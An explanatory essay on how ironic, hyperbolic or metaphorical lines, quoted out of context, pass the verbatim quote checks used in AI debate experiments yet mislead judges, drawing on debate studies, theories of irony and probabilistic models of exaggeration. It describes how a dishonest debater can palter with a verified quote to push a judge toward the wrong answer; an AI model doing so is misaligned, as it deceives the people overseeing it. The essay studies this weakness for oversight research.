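# Irony, sarcasm, hyperbole and other figurative language as misleading quoted evidence

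## Quoted evidence and sentences that are not meant literally

An exact quotation can mislead because people often say and write things they do not mean literally. A reader of the whole text usually notices the joke or exaggeration, but someone who sees only the quoted sentence may take it at face value. This problem affects research on supervising artificial intelligence, where some experiments ask a person or a model to answer a question about a long text from short quotes that other parties have chosen. Software confirms that the quotes match the text, but it cannot confirm that the speaker meant them literally.

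AI systems may come to know things that their supervisors cannot check, and these experiments imitate that gap on a small scale by hiding a long text from the supervisor. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science-fiction stories that were about 28,000 characters long on average. The experts read the story. The judge, who had to choose between two answers to a question about it, saw only the experts' arguments and the short excerpts they chose to reveal. General knowledge helped little because the stories were fiction, and in 91% of the debates the judge's starting confidence in either answer was between 45% and 55%. The questions had clear answers, since everyone who had earlier tried them with unlimited reading time had answered correctly.

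In a debate, two debaters who have read the text argue for opposing answers, and each can point out flaws in the other's case. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The experimenters assign the sides and call the debater with the correct answer honest and the other dishonest, so the labels describe roles rather than character. In consultancy, the usual comparison, a single consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, and the judge can question the consultant but hears no opponent. That difference could matter a good deal when a quote is figurative, because an opposing debater has read the lines around it and has a reason to bring them up, as far as the rules on quoting allow.

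### What the quote check certifies

Without some check, a debater could invent a convenient line. Michael and colleagues therefore highlighted certified quotes in yellow, so that the judge knew they were verbatim, and treated them as the ground-truth evidence of the debate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar task with language models as debaters. Their program converts both the quote and the story to lower case, removes the punctuation, and checks whether the quote appears in the story. It tags the quote as verified if it finds a match and as unverified otherwise, and the judge is told to trust only verified quotes. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which covers an earlier experiment of the same type, even a harmless copying error left a quote unverified.

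Of the 16 human judges who filled in a feedback form for Khan and colleagues, 81% reported that they relied mostly on quotes when deciding. The same researchers recommend long stories for debate experiments, partly because these offer usable quotes to both sides, and they note that debaters can use such quotes deceptively.

An invented passage shows how a quote can pass the check and mislead:

> The pump had failed three times since breakfast. "I'd trust my life to it," Mara said, strapping on the spare tank.

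The question is whether Mara trusted the pump. Anyone who reads both sentences will answer no. A debater assigned to argue yes quotes only "I'd trust my life to it." Khan and colleagues' program would reduce this to "id trust my life to it", find the same characters in the story, and mark the quote as verified.

Stripping the punctuation is useful here because the story has a comma where the quote has a full stop, and a stricter comparison would have rejected an accurate quote. But it also removes question marks, exclamation marks and scare quotes, the quotation marks writers put around a word to show they don't endorse it. If a story contained the line "A fine friend?", a debater could quote it as "A fine friend." and still pass the check.

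The verified tag shows that the quoted words appear in that order somewhere in the text. It doesn't show who speaks them, what "it" refers to, or whether the speaker was serious. The debater supplies all of that through ordinary argument, such as "Mara would stake her life on the pump", which no program checks. A judge who follows the instruction to trust verified quotes is right to believe that the words are in the story, but may wrongly extend that trust to the debater's reading of them.

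Ought (2020), a research organisation, ran into this with real texts. Its experts read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and picked out quotes for participants who never saw the review. One false claim was that the film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes were genuine: "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Ebert was describing immature adults in their twenties, and elsewhere the review mentions that one of them is a college graduate. Ought expressed the general pattern in probabilities. Let S be the false claim, q the quote and t the full text. Then

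P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

The quote alone makes the claim look likely, but the rest of the text cancels or explains away that support. Ought traced some of these cases to figurative language or irony, where the literal reading was more plausible without context. The pump passage fits the same pattern, where S is the claim that Mara trusted the pump.

Other work supports the broader point that accurate evidence can still steer a judge, though only by analogy. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue that a debater required to report accurately can still choose which truths to present, in what order, and how to frame them. Their mathematical model doesn't include quotes or figures of speech, and they are mainly concerned with what else a debater can convey while the verdict stays correct, whereas a figurative quote could make the verdict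 wrong. In fact-checking, the judging prompt in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gives model judges a separate verdict, "conflicting", for claims that are literally true on the surface but selectively omit context. The quote check in debate has no equivalent, because both of its outcomes concern only whether the quote was copied accurately.

### The figures of speech and the error each one causes

The literal content of a sentence is what its words mean taken at face value. The intended meaning is what the speaker or author wanted the audience to understand. The two differ in a figurative sentence, and how they differ determines what kind of mistake a judge will make.

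Verbal irony is the kind of figurative language that most often reverses an answer. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, a founding text on implied meaning, imagines a man whose close friend X has just betrayed his secret to a business rival. The man says, "X is a fine friend." Out of context, the sentence seems to praise X's loyalty, so taking it literally reverses the man's judgement.

But reversal is only the most common form of irony. Mazzarella and Pouscoulous (2023), in *Ironic speakers, vigilant hearers*, define verbal irony by the speaker's attitude: the speaker implicitly distances themselves from the thought the words express. Rival theories of irony agree on this. In one of their examples, two people leave a restaurant after a dreadful lunch and one asks, "Did you remember to get their business card?" The question has no opposite for a judge to recover, yet quoted alone,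 it looks like evidence that the diners hoped to come back. Giora and Attardo, in the encyclopedia entry *Irony*, give a harder case: "he has made such a good job of discrediting himself". The speaker does think that the man discredited himself and only the praise is insincere, so a judge who reverses every ironic sentence would get this one wrong.

Sarcasm is verbal irony with a target, usually for criticism or mockery. Loakman, Maladry and Lin (2023), in *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot*, give the example "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" The first two words, quoted alone, would pass any quote check and read as a compliment. The border between sarcasm and other irony is disputed, and Loakman and colleagues point out that much research in language technology treats the two as the same, so a figure for how well people or programs detect "sarcasm" may cover other irony too.

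Hyperbole is exaggeration that the speaker expects the audience to discount. Grice's example is "Every nice girl loves a sailor." A literal reader would take this as a rule without exceptions. The error is easier to see with numbers. If a character complains of having warned somebody a thousand times, a reader who takes this literally will greatly overestimate the number of warnings.

Understatement, which Grice calls *meiosis*, causes the opposite error. His example is "He was a little intoxicated", said of a man who had broken up all the furniture. A judge deciding whether the man was dangerously drunk would take the quote as evidence that he was not. Understatement is probably harder to catch in isolation than hyperbole, because a thousand warnings sounds unlikely, whereas people often mean "a little intoxicated" literally.

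A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, so taking it literally produces a false claim. Grice's "You are the cream in my coffee" does little harm, because no person can be cream and the judge will see at once that the sentence is not literal. "The restaurant was a trap", which Mazzarella and Pouscoulous use, is more dangerous, because in a thriller the restaurant might well be a trap. The science-fiction stories in the debate experiments make real-world impossibility a weaker warning sign, since a judge who knows that a story contains robots cannot safely dismiss "she was made of steel" as a figure of speech.

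Unlike the other figures, a rhetorical question asserts nothing on its surface. Speakers ask it to persuade or to signal a stance rather than to get information (Yao, Anand and colleagues, 2026, *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*). For example, "Who would ever agree with this?" is a criticism from a character whose mind is made up. If a judge must decide whether that character was undecided, the quote alone looks like real doubt.

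A remark can combine figures of speech. Grice notes that a speaker can say "You are the cream in my coffee" ironically, so the hearer must first interpret it as "You are my pride and joy" and then as "You are my bane." Mara's remark also has two layers. Said sincerely, "I'd trust my life to it" would be strong and perhaps exaggerated praise, and the irony reverses that praise. A judge who noticed only the exaggeration would conclude that Mara trusted the pump fairly well, and would still choose the wrong answer.

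### Lies and honest mistakes

A quoted sentence can also be false because the speaker was lying or misinformed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, with the intention that the other person believe it to be true. A misinformed speaker is not lying, because they believe what they say. An ironic speaker does not believe the literal content, but is normally not lying either, because they do not intend the hearer to believe it.

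Grice draws the same distinction. On his account, conversation rests on shared expectations, including that speakers do not say what they believe to be false. A liar breaks this expectation and hopes nobody notices, while an ironist breaks it blatantly and means the hearer to notice. As Mazzarella and Pouscoulous discuss, the ironist, unlike the liar, wants the hearer to know that the literal content is false.

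The distinction affects which answer is right. Mara's six words could appear in any of the following stories, and the quote check would give the same result for each.

| What the rest of the story contains | Did Mara trust the pump? | Was the pump reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Mara has seen it fail and is joking with a crewmate (irony) | No | No |
| Mara has seen it fail and is selling it to a stranger (lie) | No | No |
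| The pump has failed, but nobody has told Mara (honest mistake) | Yes | No |
| The pump has never failed and Mara means what she says | Yes | Yes, so far |

In the third story, the literal reading gives the right answer about Mara and the wrong one about the pump. A judge therefore needs to know more than whether the quoted sentence is true. The lie and the joke lead to the same two answers, but a debater exposing the lie would look for Mara's motive to deceive, while a debater exposing the joke would look for signs that her listener knew she was joking.

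Some figurative statements are borderline cases of lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man named Yin who has no girlfriend but wants people to think he has one. When a friend who already suspects a secret romance asks him about it, Yin answers in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend", hoping that the friend will believe the literal words. Under the traditional definition, this is a lie. Philosophers disagree about a gardener with a failed crop who boasts, "We've got tomatoes coming out of our ears." Some call it a lie, while others say that a metaphor cannot be one. Either way, a judge who correctly interpreted the metaphor as a claim to have plenty of tomatoes, and believed it, would be wrong about the crop, so working out what a speaker meant is a separate task from deciding whether to believe it.

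Mara deceives nobody in the original passage. Her companion knows about the pump, and she is not addressing the judge. Any deception comes from the debater, and it can take a form that the encyclopedia distinguishes from lying. For example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a truthful but misleading statement a palter. A debater does much the same by reporting that Mara said "I'd trust my life to it" and leaving the judge to conclude that she trusted the pump. A debater who adds "so she trusted the pump", while knowing better, states an outright falsehood. A debater may also have missed the joke and quoted the line in good faith. In each case the judge would see the same quoted words with the same verified tag, and could not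 tell from the quote which of these had happened.

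## How readers work out a figurative meaning, and what a quote removes

Readers of the whole pump scene can tell that Mara is joking without being told. They connect her words with the three breakdowns and the spare tank so quickly that it hardly feels like reasoning. Linguists and psychologists have proposed three main theories of how this reasoning works for irony. The theories disagree about what an ironist is doing, but each implies that a reader must know certain things to get the joke, and a short quote leaves out most of them.

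### Irony as open violation, echo or pretence

Grice treated irony as a kind of implicature, his term for something a speaker conveys without saying it. In his example, a speaker says "X is a fine friend" about a friend who has betrayed him. The hearer reasons that the speaker cannot believe this and, since everyone present knows that, is not trying to fool anybody. So either the remark is pointless or the speaker wants to convey something else, which should be closely related to his words. The closest candidate is that X is not a fine friend.

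Grice also wrote that, to work out an implicature, a hearer relies on the ordinary meaning of the words and what they refer to, the assumption that the speaker is cooperating, the context, and relevant background knowledge. Both speaker and hearer must have all of this, and must know or assume that they both have it. A judge who sees only "I'd trust my life to it" has the ordinary meaning of the words and little else on this list.

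If the judge learns that the pump had failed three times, Mara's praise looks undeserved, but it could still be a joke, a lie or an honest mistake. To recognise irony on Grice's account, the judge must also know that Mara was aware of the failures and could count on her companion to be aware of them too. The spare tank is good evidence that Mara knew, and the companion's presence on board suggests that she could expect her companion to know.

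Grice's account has trouble with ironic remarks that are literally true. If a crewmate left the pump in pieces on the floor, Mara might say, "I love working with people who finish a job." She does love working with such people, so she has said nothing she believes is false. Taking her to mean the opposite would imply, absurdly, that she dislikes reliable colleagues. A defender of Grice could reply that she has openly broken a different rule, that remarks must be relevant. That would explain why the crewmate looks for a hidden meaning, but not how the crewmate finds the right one.

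In *Irony and the Use–Mention Distinction* (1981), Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson base their theory on the difference between using a sentence to assert something and mentioning it to comment on it. They argue that someone who says "What lovely weather" ironically is echoing a thought, such as yesterday's cheerful forecast, to show what they think of it. They reject the traditional view that the remark has the figurative meaning "What awful weather". Their theory explains Mara's true remark about finishing a job. She echoes a standard that everyone on board accepts, and scorns the idea that the crewmate has met it.

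On this account, readers recognise irony only if they identify the thought behind the words and see that the speaker rejects it. Jorgensen, Miller and Sperber (1984) tested this in *Test of the Mention Theory of Irony*. If irony is an echo, the speaker needs something to echo, whereas the traditional theory has no such requirement. They gave readers short anecdotes with and without an earlier remark that the ironic line could echo, and the results favoured the echo theory. A debater who cuts a quote out of a conversation removes the earlier remark much as the experiment did, but a bare quote also leaves out the rest of the anecdote.

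However, people are sometimes ironic when nobody has said anything beforehand. Sperber and Wilson (1998), in *Irony and relevance*, discuss one such remark, "Oh great. That's nice". They say the speaker echoes a thought about what is always desirable, since people always want things to go well. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any favourable remark then has something to echo. It also means that a judge who finds no earlier remark in the available quotes cannot conclude that the speaker was sincere. Ironic blame should depend more on an earlier remark. If Mara says "What a dreadful pump" about one that works perfectly, the irony is hard to follow unless somebody had predicted that the pump would be dreadful.

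Nobody in the pump passage vouches for the pump, so Mara must be echoing a general hope that the air supply will work, or perhaps the sort of thing people say when they recommend equipment. If the quartermaster had told the crew two pages earlier, "You can trust your lives to this pump," Mara's line would have an obvious source. But a judge who saw only those two lines could easily think she agreed, because it is the breakdowns that show she rejects the idea.

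In the third theory, described in *On the pretense theory of irony* (Clark and Gerrig, 1984), the ironist pretends to be someone with poor judgment talking to an uninitiated audience. The intended listeners are meant to see through the act and so discover the ironist's attitude to that foolish speaker and to anyone who would believe them. On this view, Mara is pretending to be a satisfied customer, and her companion has to realise both that she is not one and that she expects the act to be obvious.

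The pretence involves an imaginary listener who would take the words at face value. A debate judge who receives only the quote is in the same position as that listener.

The pretence theory fits less well when only part of a sentence is ironic. One example, from Giora and Attardo, is the remark that a man "has made such a good job of discrediting himself". It is hard to imagine a naive person saying all of this sincerely, because they would have to regard discrediting oneself as an achievement. Only the praise is insincere, so the speaker seems to start and stop pretending within a single clause, and a reader needs to know which words are part of the pretence.

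Popa-Wyatt (2014), who combines the echo and pretence theories, points out that both explain ironic meaning as the expression of an attitude and reject the Gricean idea of saying one thing and meaning another. A judge does not need to settle the dispute, but the most useful evidence in the source text differs from theory to theory, and none of it is in the quoted words. On Grice's account, the most useful evidence is the three breakdowns. A reader who thinks of irony as an echo would also look for the quartermaster's promise, and one who thinks of it as pretence would look for signs of a performance, such as a narrator's comment that Mara put on a salesman's voice.

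### Cues inside and outside the sentence

Some evidence of a figurative meaning is in the wording itself. Ironic praise often uses extreme adjectives and intensifiers, as in "absolutely wonderful", or an interjection such as "gosh". Some set phrases, such as "yeah, right", are ironic so often that they almost function as labels for irony. A sentence can also pair a positive word with a bad situation. Readers need little surrounding text to recognize the irony in "I just love being woken at four by the alarm" because most people know that being woken at four is unpleasant.

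Odd phrasing can be a cue too. In one of Grice's examples, a reviewer writes that Miss X "produced a series of sounds" corresponding closely to the score of "Home Sweet Home". The reader infers that the reviewer avoided the word "sang" because the performance was terrible. Readers can easily make the same inference from a quote if it is long enough, since anyone who knows English knows that the simpler word was available. But a debater who cut the quote down to "corresponded closely with the score" could present the insult as praise for accuracy.

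Readers recognize hyperbole and metaphor mainly because the literal meaning is implausible or impossible. Grice explains why a hearer treats an impossible metaphor differently from irony. If "You are the cream in my coffee" were ironic, it would mean that you are not the cream in my coffee, which is true of everybody and not worth saying. The hearer therefore looks for a way in which the person resembles cream. A quote preserves the words, but readers need their own knowledge to see that the literal meaning is implausible, and that knowledge is a weaker guide in science fiction.

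A quote may keep or drop punctuation and capital letters. An exclamation mark, scare quotes or capitals, as in "SO reliable", can hint at irony, but a debater could leave all of these out and still pass Khan and colleagues' quote check. Even when they remain, most cues inside the sentence are weak evidence of irony, because people who are sincerely delighted also write "absolutely wonderful!"

The evidence outside the sentence is more varied. The facts of the scene come first, because they show whether the literal content could be true and whether the speaker knew it. The previous speaker's words may contain the thought that an ironist is echoing, or the question that a remark answers. The speaker's habits also matter, since a character who has joked on every page is probably joking again. Genre and place of publication matter too, as the same sentence about a politician can be sincere on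 one political forum and mockery on another.

Giora and Attardo describe a dispute over whether irony has a distinct tone of voice or whether listeners only notice a contrast with the context. In written fiction, readers rely on the narrator to convey tone through phrases like "she said drily". These phrases usually come just before or after the quotation marks, so a debater can easily cut them off.

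The last outside cue is what the writer leaves out. Grice imagines a philosophy teacher who writes a reference for a student and says only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader concludes that the student is bad at philosophy, because the teacher must know more and has chosen not to write it. If a debater quotes the sentence about English and attendance, it looks like modest praise from what might be a longer and warmer letter. No second quote from the letter could correct this impression, because the reader needs to know that the teacher wrote nothing else.

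The table applies these cues to examples of each figure.

| Figure | Quoted words | Cue that survives | Cue that is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | "X is a fine friend" | None | X's betrayal, and the listeners' knowledge of it |
| Sarcasm | "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" | The insulting question, if the quote includes it | How strong the perfume was |
| Hyperbole | "I've warned you a thousand times" | The implausible number | How many warnings there were |
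| Understatement | "He was a little intoxicated" | None | The broken furniture |
| Metaphor, impossible | "You are the cream in my coffee" | A person cannot be cream | What the speaker feels about this person |
| Metaphor, possible | "The restaurant was a trap" | None | What happened at the restaurant |
| Rhetorical question | "Who would ever agree with this?" | The word "ever", weakly | The speaker's settled opinion |

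Irony and understatement are the hardest to recognise in a quote because their literal content is often ordinary. Hyperbole and impossible metaphors are easier to recognise, but a judge who sees that "a thousand times" is an exaggeration still doesn't know whether there were three warnings or thirty. Mara's line, "I'd trust my life to it", is extreme enough to show that she is speaking forcefully, but forceful sincere praise would look identical.

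### A probabilistic model of exaggeration

The theories of irony describe what a reader needs, but not how much difference it makes when some of it is missing. Rational Speech Act models quantify this. In these models, a listener works out what a speaker probably meant by considering which meanings would have led the speaker to choose those words. *Nonliteral understanding of number words* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to exaggeration. If a friend says she waited 30 minutes for a table, you assume she waited about half an hour, but if she says she waited a million years, you assume that the wait was much shorter than that and that she was annoyed.

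Earlier versions of the model could not produce the second interpretation. In those versions, the speaker always wants to convey the true state of the world, so a plainly false sentence is never the best choice. Kao and colleagues added the speaker's feeling about the situation to the meaning and let the speaker care about conveying only part of that meaning. A speaker who mainly wants to communicate annoyance may then do best with a false number.

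The model has three layers. In the formulas, u is the utterance, s is the actual state of the world (here a price), a is the speaker's feeling, or affect (1 if the speaker thinks the item too expensive and 0 if not), and g is the speaker's goal. The first layer is an imaginary literal listener, who takes every number at face value and infers the feeling that usually goes with that price:

L₀(s, a | u) = P(a | s) if s = u, and 0 otherwise.

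The second layer is a speaker who chooses words with this listener in mind:

S₁(u | s, a, g) ∝ e^(−C(u)) × Σ L₀(s′, a′ | u), where the sum covers every pair (s′, a′) with g(s′, a′) = g(s, a).

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. C(u) is the effort of saying u. The goal g picks out the part of the meaning the speaker cares about, which may be the price, the feeling or both. The sum measures how likely the literal listener is to get that part right. If the goal is to convey only the feeling, the speaker loses nothing when the listener gets the price wrong.

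The third layer is the pragmatic listener, who stands for a real person trying to understand the remark. This listener does not know the speaker's goal and considers every possibility:

L₁(s, a | u) ∝ P(s) × P(a | s) × Σ_g P(g) × S₁(u | s, a, g).

P(s) is the prior probability of each price, meaning how likely it was before anyone spoke. Suppose a friend says that an electric kettle cost 10,000 dollars. Almost no kettle costs that much, so the literal reading has a very low prior. But the remark would still effectively tell a literal listener that the speaker found the kettle expensive. The pragmatic listener concludes that the speaker probably wanted to convey this, and that the true price was much lower.

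To test the model, Kao and colleagues first asked 30 people how likely various prices were for electric kettles, watches and laptops, and another 30 how likely a buyer would be to find each price too high. The model used these answers as its priors. Another 120 people then read short scenes in which a friend asks whether an item was expensive and the buyer states a price. They rated how likely each possible actual price was. After the researchers adjusted two parameters to fit the data, the model's predictions correlated with these ratings at 0.968, where 1 is a perfect match. People treated a stated price as exaggerated more often when it was unlikely for that item, so "1,000 dollars" sounded more exaggerated for a kettle than for a laptop.

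In a second experiment, 160 people were told both the real price and what the buyer said, and judged whether the buyer thought the item was too expensive. For the same real price, they attributed more annoyance to a buyer who exaggerated. The model's predictions correlated less closely with these ratings, at 0.775, but the ratings were noisy, and the correlation between two halves of the data was only 0.833.

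Kao and colleagues also removed parts of the model to see what each contributed. Without uncertainty about the speaker's goal, the model interpreted "The electric kettle cost 1,000 dollars" entirely literally. When they replaced the measured price priors with a uniform prior, which treats all the prices as equally likely, the model no longer reproduced the pattern of exaggeration in people's answers. A judge reading quotes from an unfamiliar story can be in a similar position. If a character says that a valve cost a thousand credits and the judge doesn't know what a credit buys, the judge can't tell whether the price is exaggerated.

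The friend's question in the experiment is also a cue. "Was it expensive?" invites the buyer's opinion, whereas "What do I owe you?" would call for the actual price. The model gives every goal the same prior probability, so it doesn't use this cue, but a reader could. A debater who quotes only the reply removes this cue to what the speaker was trying to convey.

### Extending the model to irony

Kao and Goodman (2015), in *Let's talk (ironically) about the weather*, applied the same approach to irony. They kept the three layers but wrote the speaker's choice in a slightly different form. The utility U of an utterance is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener gets the relevant part of the meaning right:

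Suppose a speaker has a feeling A about a state of the world s, and a goal q that determines which aspects of s and A they want to convey. The utility of an utterance u is then U(u | s, A, q) = log Σ L_literal(s′, A′ | u), summed over every s′ and A′ for which q(s′, A′) = q(s, A). L_literal is the probability that a listener who takes u literally assigns to each combination of state and feeling, so utility rises with the total probability of the combinations that match the speaker's on the aspects q picks out.

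Here q is the question the speaker wants to answer, and it has the same role as the goal g. A is the speaker's feeling, which can now have more than one dimension. The speaker chooses u with probability proportional to e^(λU), where λ controls how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The pragmatic listener then combines this probability with the priors as before.

Their first simulations used one dimension of feeling, valence, which is whether the speaker feels good or bad about something. The test sentence was "The weather is terrible." When the weather was probably bad, the model interpreted the sentence as an exaggeration, meaning that the weather was merely bad. When the weather was almost certainly amazing, the model still interpreted the sentence literally. A pleased speaker with only valence to convey has no reason to say "terrible", because the word gives a literal listener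 no true information.

Adding a second dimension, arousal, solved the problem. Arousal is psychologists' term for the intensity of a feeling, whether good or bad. Terrible weather and amazing weather both provoke strong feelings, so someone who wants to convey only intensity could use either word. When the model included this goal and a prior strongly favouring amazing weather, it interpreted "terrible" as "amazing". With the same prior, it took "The weather is ok" to mean that the weather was neutral, so it was not simply ignoring the sentence in favour of the prior. The model also offers an answer to the long-standing objection that Grice never explained why it would be rational to say the opposite of what one means. In the model, the opposite word still carries true information about how strongly the speaker feels.

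For comparison with human readers, Kao and Goodman used nine photographs of weather, from sunshine to rain and snow. One group of 49 people judged how a person looking at each view would rate the weather and feel about it, which supplied the priors. Another 59 people saw the photographs with a remark such as "The weather is terrible!" and judged what the speaker really thought. The photograph strongly affected how people interpreted the remark. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated it 0.90 for irony beside one sunny picture and 0.15 beside one bad-weather picture.

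The table gives the correlations between people's interpretations and several versions of the model. The last row is an estimate of the highest correlation that noise in the ratings would allow.

| Version of the model | Actual weather | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence only, taken literally | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Photograph only, sentence ignored | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Both, with valence only | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
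| Both, with valence and arousal | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Best possible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

The first two rows are the most relevant to quoted evidence. The model in the first row took the sentence literally and ignored the scene. It matched people's judgements about the weather much less well than the model in the second row, which looked only at the scene. A judge who takes a bare quote at face value is doing something close to what the first model did. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary quotes, because the researchers chose scenes where irony was likely and the photographs made the weather obvious. Most sentences in a story are sincere, and the surrounding scene seldom makes the truth as clear as a picture of a storm does.

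The model also simplifies irony considerably. Kao and Goodman acknowledge that it does not capture what the echo and pretence theories describe, such as reminding a listener of an earlier prediction that turned out to be wrong. They also fitted three parameters to the same data they used for the comparison. Still, this simple model reproduces the main effect, and its formula explicitly represents context as the prior.

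### A calculation with only the prior changed

A reduced version of this model is small enough to work through by hand for Mara and the pump. Suppose she distrusts the pump, thinks it adequate or trusts it completely. She can say "It's a death trap", "It'll do" or "I'd trust my life to it", and a literal listener would match each remark to the corresponding opinion. Only the two extreme opinions come with strong feeling. Mara wants either to convey her opinion or to convey only how strongly she feels, each with probability ½. All the remarks take equal effort, and λ is 1.

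If her goal is to convey her opinion, she says "I'd trust my life to it" only if she trusts the pump. If her goal is to convey strong feeling, either extreme remark will do, so she chooses each with probability ½, whether she loves the pump or hates it. The probability that she says "I'd trust my life to it" is therefore:

- if she trusts the pump, ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾
- if she distrusts it, ½ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ¼
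- if she thinks it adequate, 0.

These three numbers depend only on Mara, so they are the same for every reader. The prior, meaning how likely each opinion seemed before she spoke, differs between readers. To get the final probabilities, a reader multiplies each prior by the matching number and rescales. For someone who has read about the three breakdowns and the spare tank, reasonable priors might be 0.90 for distrust, 0.05 for adequate and 0.05 for trust. The products are 0.90 × ¼ = 0.225 for distrust and 0.05 × ¾ = 0.0375 for trust. The probability that Mara distrusts the pump is then 0.225 ÷ (0.225 + 0.0375), or about 0.86.

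The next table repeats the calculation for readers who have seen less. The priors are invented for illustration.

| What the reader has seen | Prior: distrusts / adequate / trusts | After the remark: distrusts | After the remark: trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole passage | 0.90 / 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| The remark and the spare tank | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The remark alone | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

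The reader of the whole passage is fairly sure that Mara is being ironic, and the reader of the bare quote is fairly sure she is sincere, though both applied the same formula correctly. In this version, the remark is three times as likely from someone who means it, so the ironic reading is more likely only when distrust starts out more than three times as likely as trust. The judges in Michael and colleagues' debates mostly started within a few points of 50–50. A judge who began with even odds on whether Mara trusted the pump would also end at 75% for the wrong answer after seeing this quote, if nothing else in the debate changed their mind.

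All three readers agree that Mara does not find the pump merely adequate, because someone with a mild opinion would not have said this. The quote is good evidence that she feels strongly about the pump but poor evidence of whether she likes it. Hyperbole worked similarly in Kao and colleagues' experiments, where an exaggerated price was a poor guide to the actual price, but people inferred from it that the buyer was annoyed. How much a figurative quote misleads a judge therefore depends partly on the question the judge has to answer.

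The calculation can also represent a speaker's habits, by changing the probability that Mara only wants to express strong feeling. If this probability is w instead of ½, the remark multiplies the prior odds of distrust against trust by w ÷ (2 − w). Kao and Goodman's best fit for the weather remarks gave the goal of conveying arousal a probability of 0.4. Using that for w would multiply the odds by ¼, making the literal reading slightly stronger than in the table. A judge who knows that Mara never gives a straight answer might set w to 1. The multiplier is then 1, so the remark leaves the odds unchanged, and the judge still needs some fact about the pump, or about what Mara knew of it, to conclude that she distrusted it. Real readers might lean towards distrust, because people are more often ironic by praising something bad than by criticising something good, a difference this small model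 leaves out.

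## How well people detect irony and sarcasm without the surrounding text

The pump calculation used invented probabilities, so it can't show how often real readers miss a joke. Researchers have studied this by giving people a remark with little or no context and asking whether the speaker was being ironic or sarcastic. People often get this wrong, both by missing irony and by seeing it in sincere remarks.

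In *Recognizing Verbal Irony in Spontaneous Speech*, Fox Tree and Bryant (2002) presented people with ironic and sincere remarks from radio talk shows, either in writing or as recordings, with or without written information about the context. People who read the remarks without the context could not tell the two kinds apart and rated them as equally ironic. People used both the sound and the context, when they had them, to work out what the speaker meant.

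A judge who sees a bare quote is in much the same position as the people who read the remarks without context. But radio talk is probably hard to judge from a transcript, which removes the tone of voice the speakers could rely on. A novelist knows that readers will see only words, so may make a joke easier to recognise.

Kreuz and Caucci (2007), in *Lexical Influences on the Perception of Sarcasm*, took excerpts from published writing that contained the phrase "said sarcastically", deleted the word "sarcastically", and showed the excerpts to college students. The students still rated the characters' statements as more likely to be sarcastic than statements in similar excerpts that had never contained the word. Interjections such as "gee" and "gosh" accounted for part of the difference in ratings. On average, then, readers can detect some sarcasm without the narrator's label. However, the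 excerpts still included some narration, whereas a debater can quote the spoken words alone.

### Readers who could ask for context

Wallace, Choe and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Require Context to Infer Ironic Intent (so Computers Probably do, too)*, recorded when readers felt they needed more than the words to judge irony. They collected 3,020 comments from six Reddit forums, three about politics, two about religion and one about technology. Three undergraduates independently marked each of the comments' 10,401 sentences as ironic or not.

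The researchers gave the students little guidance on what counts as irony, partly to see how far people agree without it. The students' labels matched 84% of the time on average, but people who mark most sentences as sincere will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, averaged 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The students first saw only the comment. If they could not decide, they could press a button to see the discussion thread or the web page under discussion, but they had to give a provisional label first. The software logged both this and their final label. The students asked for context on 30% of comments on average, but the rate varied from 12% for one student to 56% for another. The amount of context a remark needs therefore seems to depend a good deal on the reader.

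If at least one of the students finally marked a comment as containing irony, the odds that any of them had asked for context were about 4.5 times as high as for other comments. Wallace and colleagues report this as a regression coefficient of 1.508 and don't give the two percentages behind it. As an invented example, if students had asked for context on 40% of the unironic comments, they would have asked for it on about 75% of the ironic ones.

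This doesn't show that the context revealed the irony, since a student might ask for context because a comment already sounded ironic. The log of changed labels is more informative. The next table gives the number of comments in each category, counting only those for which the student had asked for context.

| Student | Ironic before and after | Ironic, then not ironic | Not ironic before or after | Not ironic, then ironic |
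|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 86 | 174 | 30 |
| 2 | 152 | 90 | 529 | 51 |
| 3 | 176 | 207 | 364 | 25 |

The students changed their minds in about a quarter of these cases. They dropped 383 of their 775 provisional "ironic" labels, or 49%, but 106 of their 1,173 provisional "not ironic" labels, or 9%. So when these readers were unsure, they used context more often to correct a false suspicion of irony than to find irony they had missed.

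The log covers only comments that a student had doubts about, though, so the 9% is not the rate at which people miss irony. A reader who confidently takes "X is a fine friend" as sincere praise would never press the button. Nobody knows how many labels would have changed if the students had seen the context for every comment.

One of the comments shows how much context a reader may need. It began "Great idea on the talkathon Cruz" and said that Senator Ted Cruz had made the Republicans "look like the sane ones". All three students asked for context. The comment appeared on the conservative forum, which suggested that the praise was sincere because Cruz is a conservative. But the commenter had repeatedly criticised Cruz in other comments, and all three concluded that the praise was ironic. A reader who saw only the forum's name might have become more confident in the wrong reading. In a debate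 about a story, the comparable context would be a character's remarks in earlier chapters, far from the quoted line.

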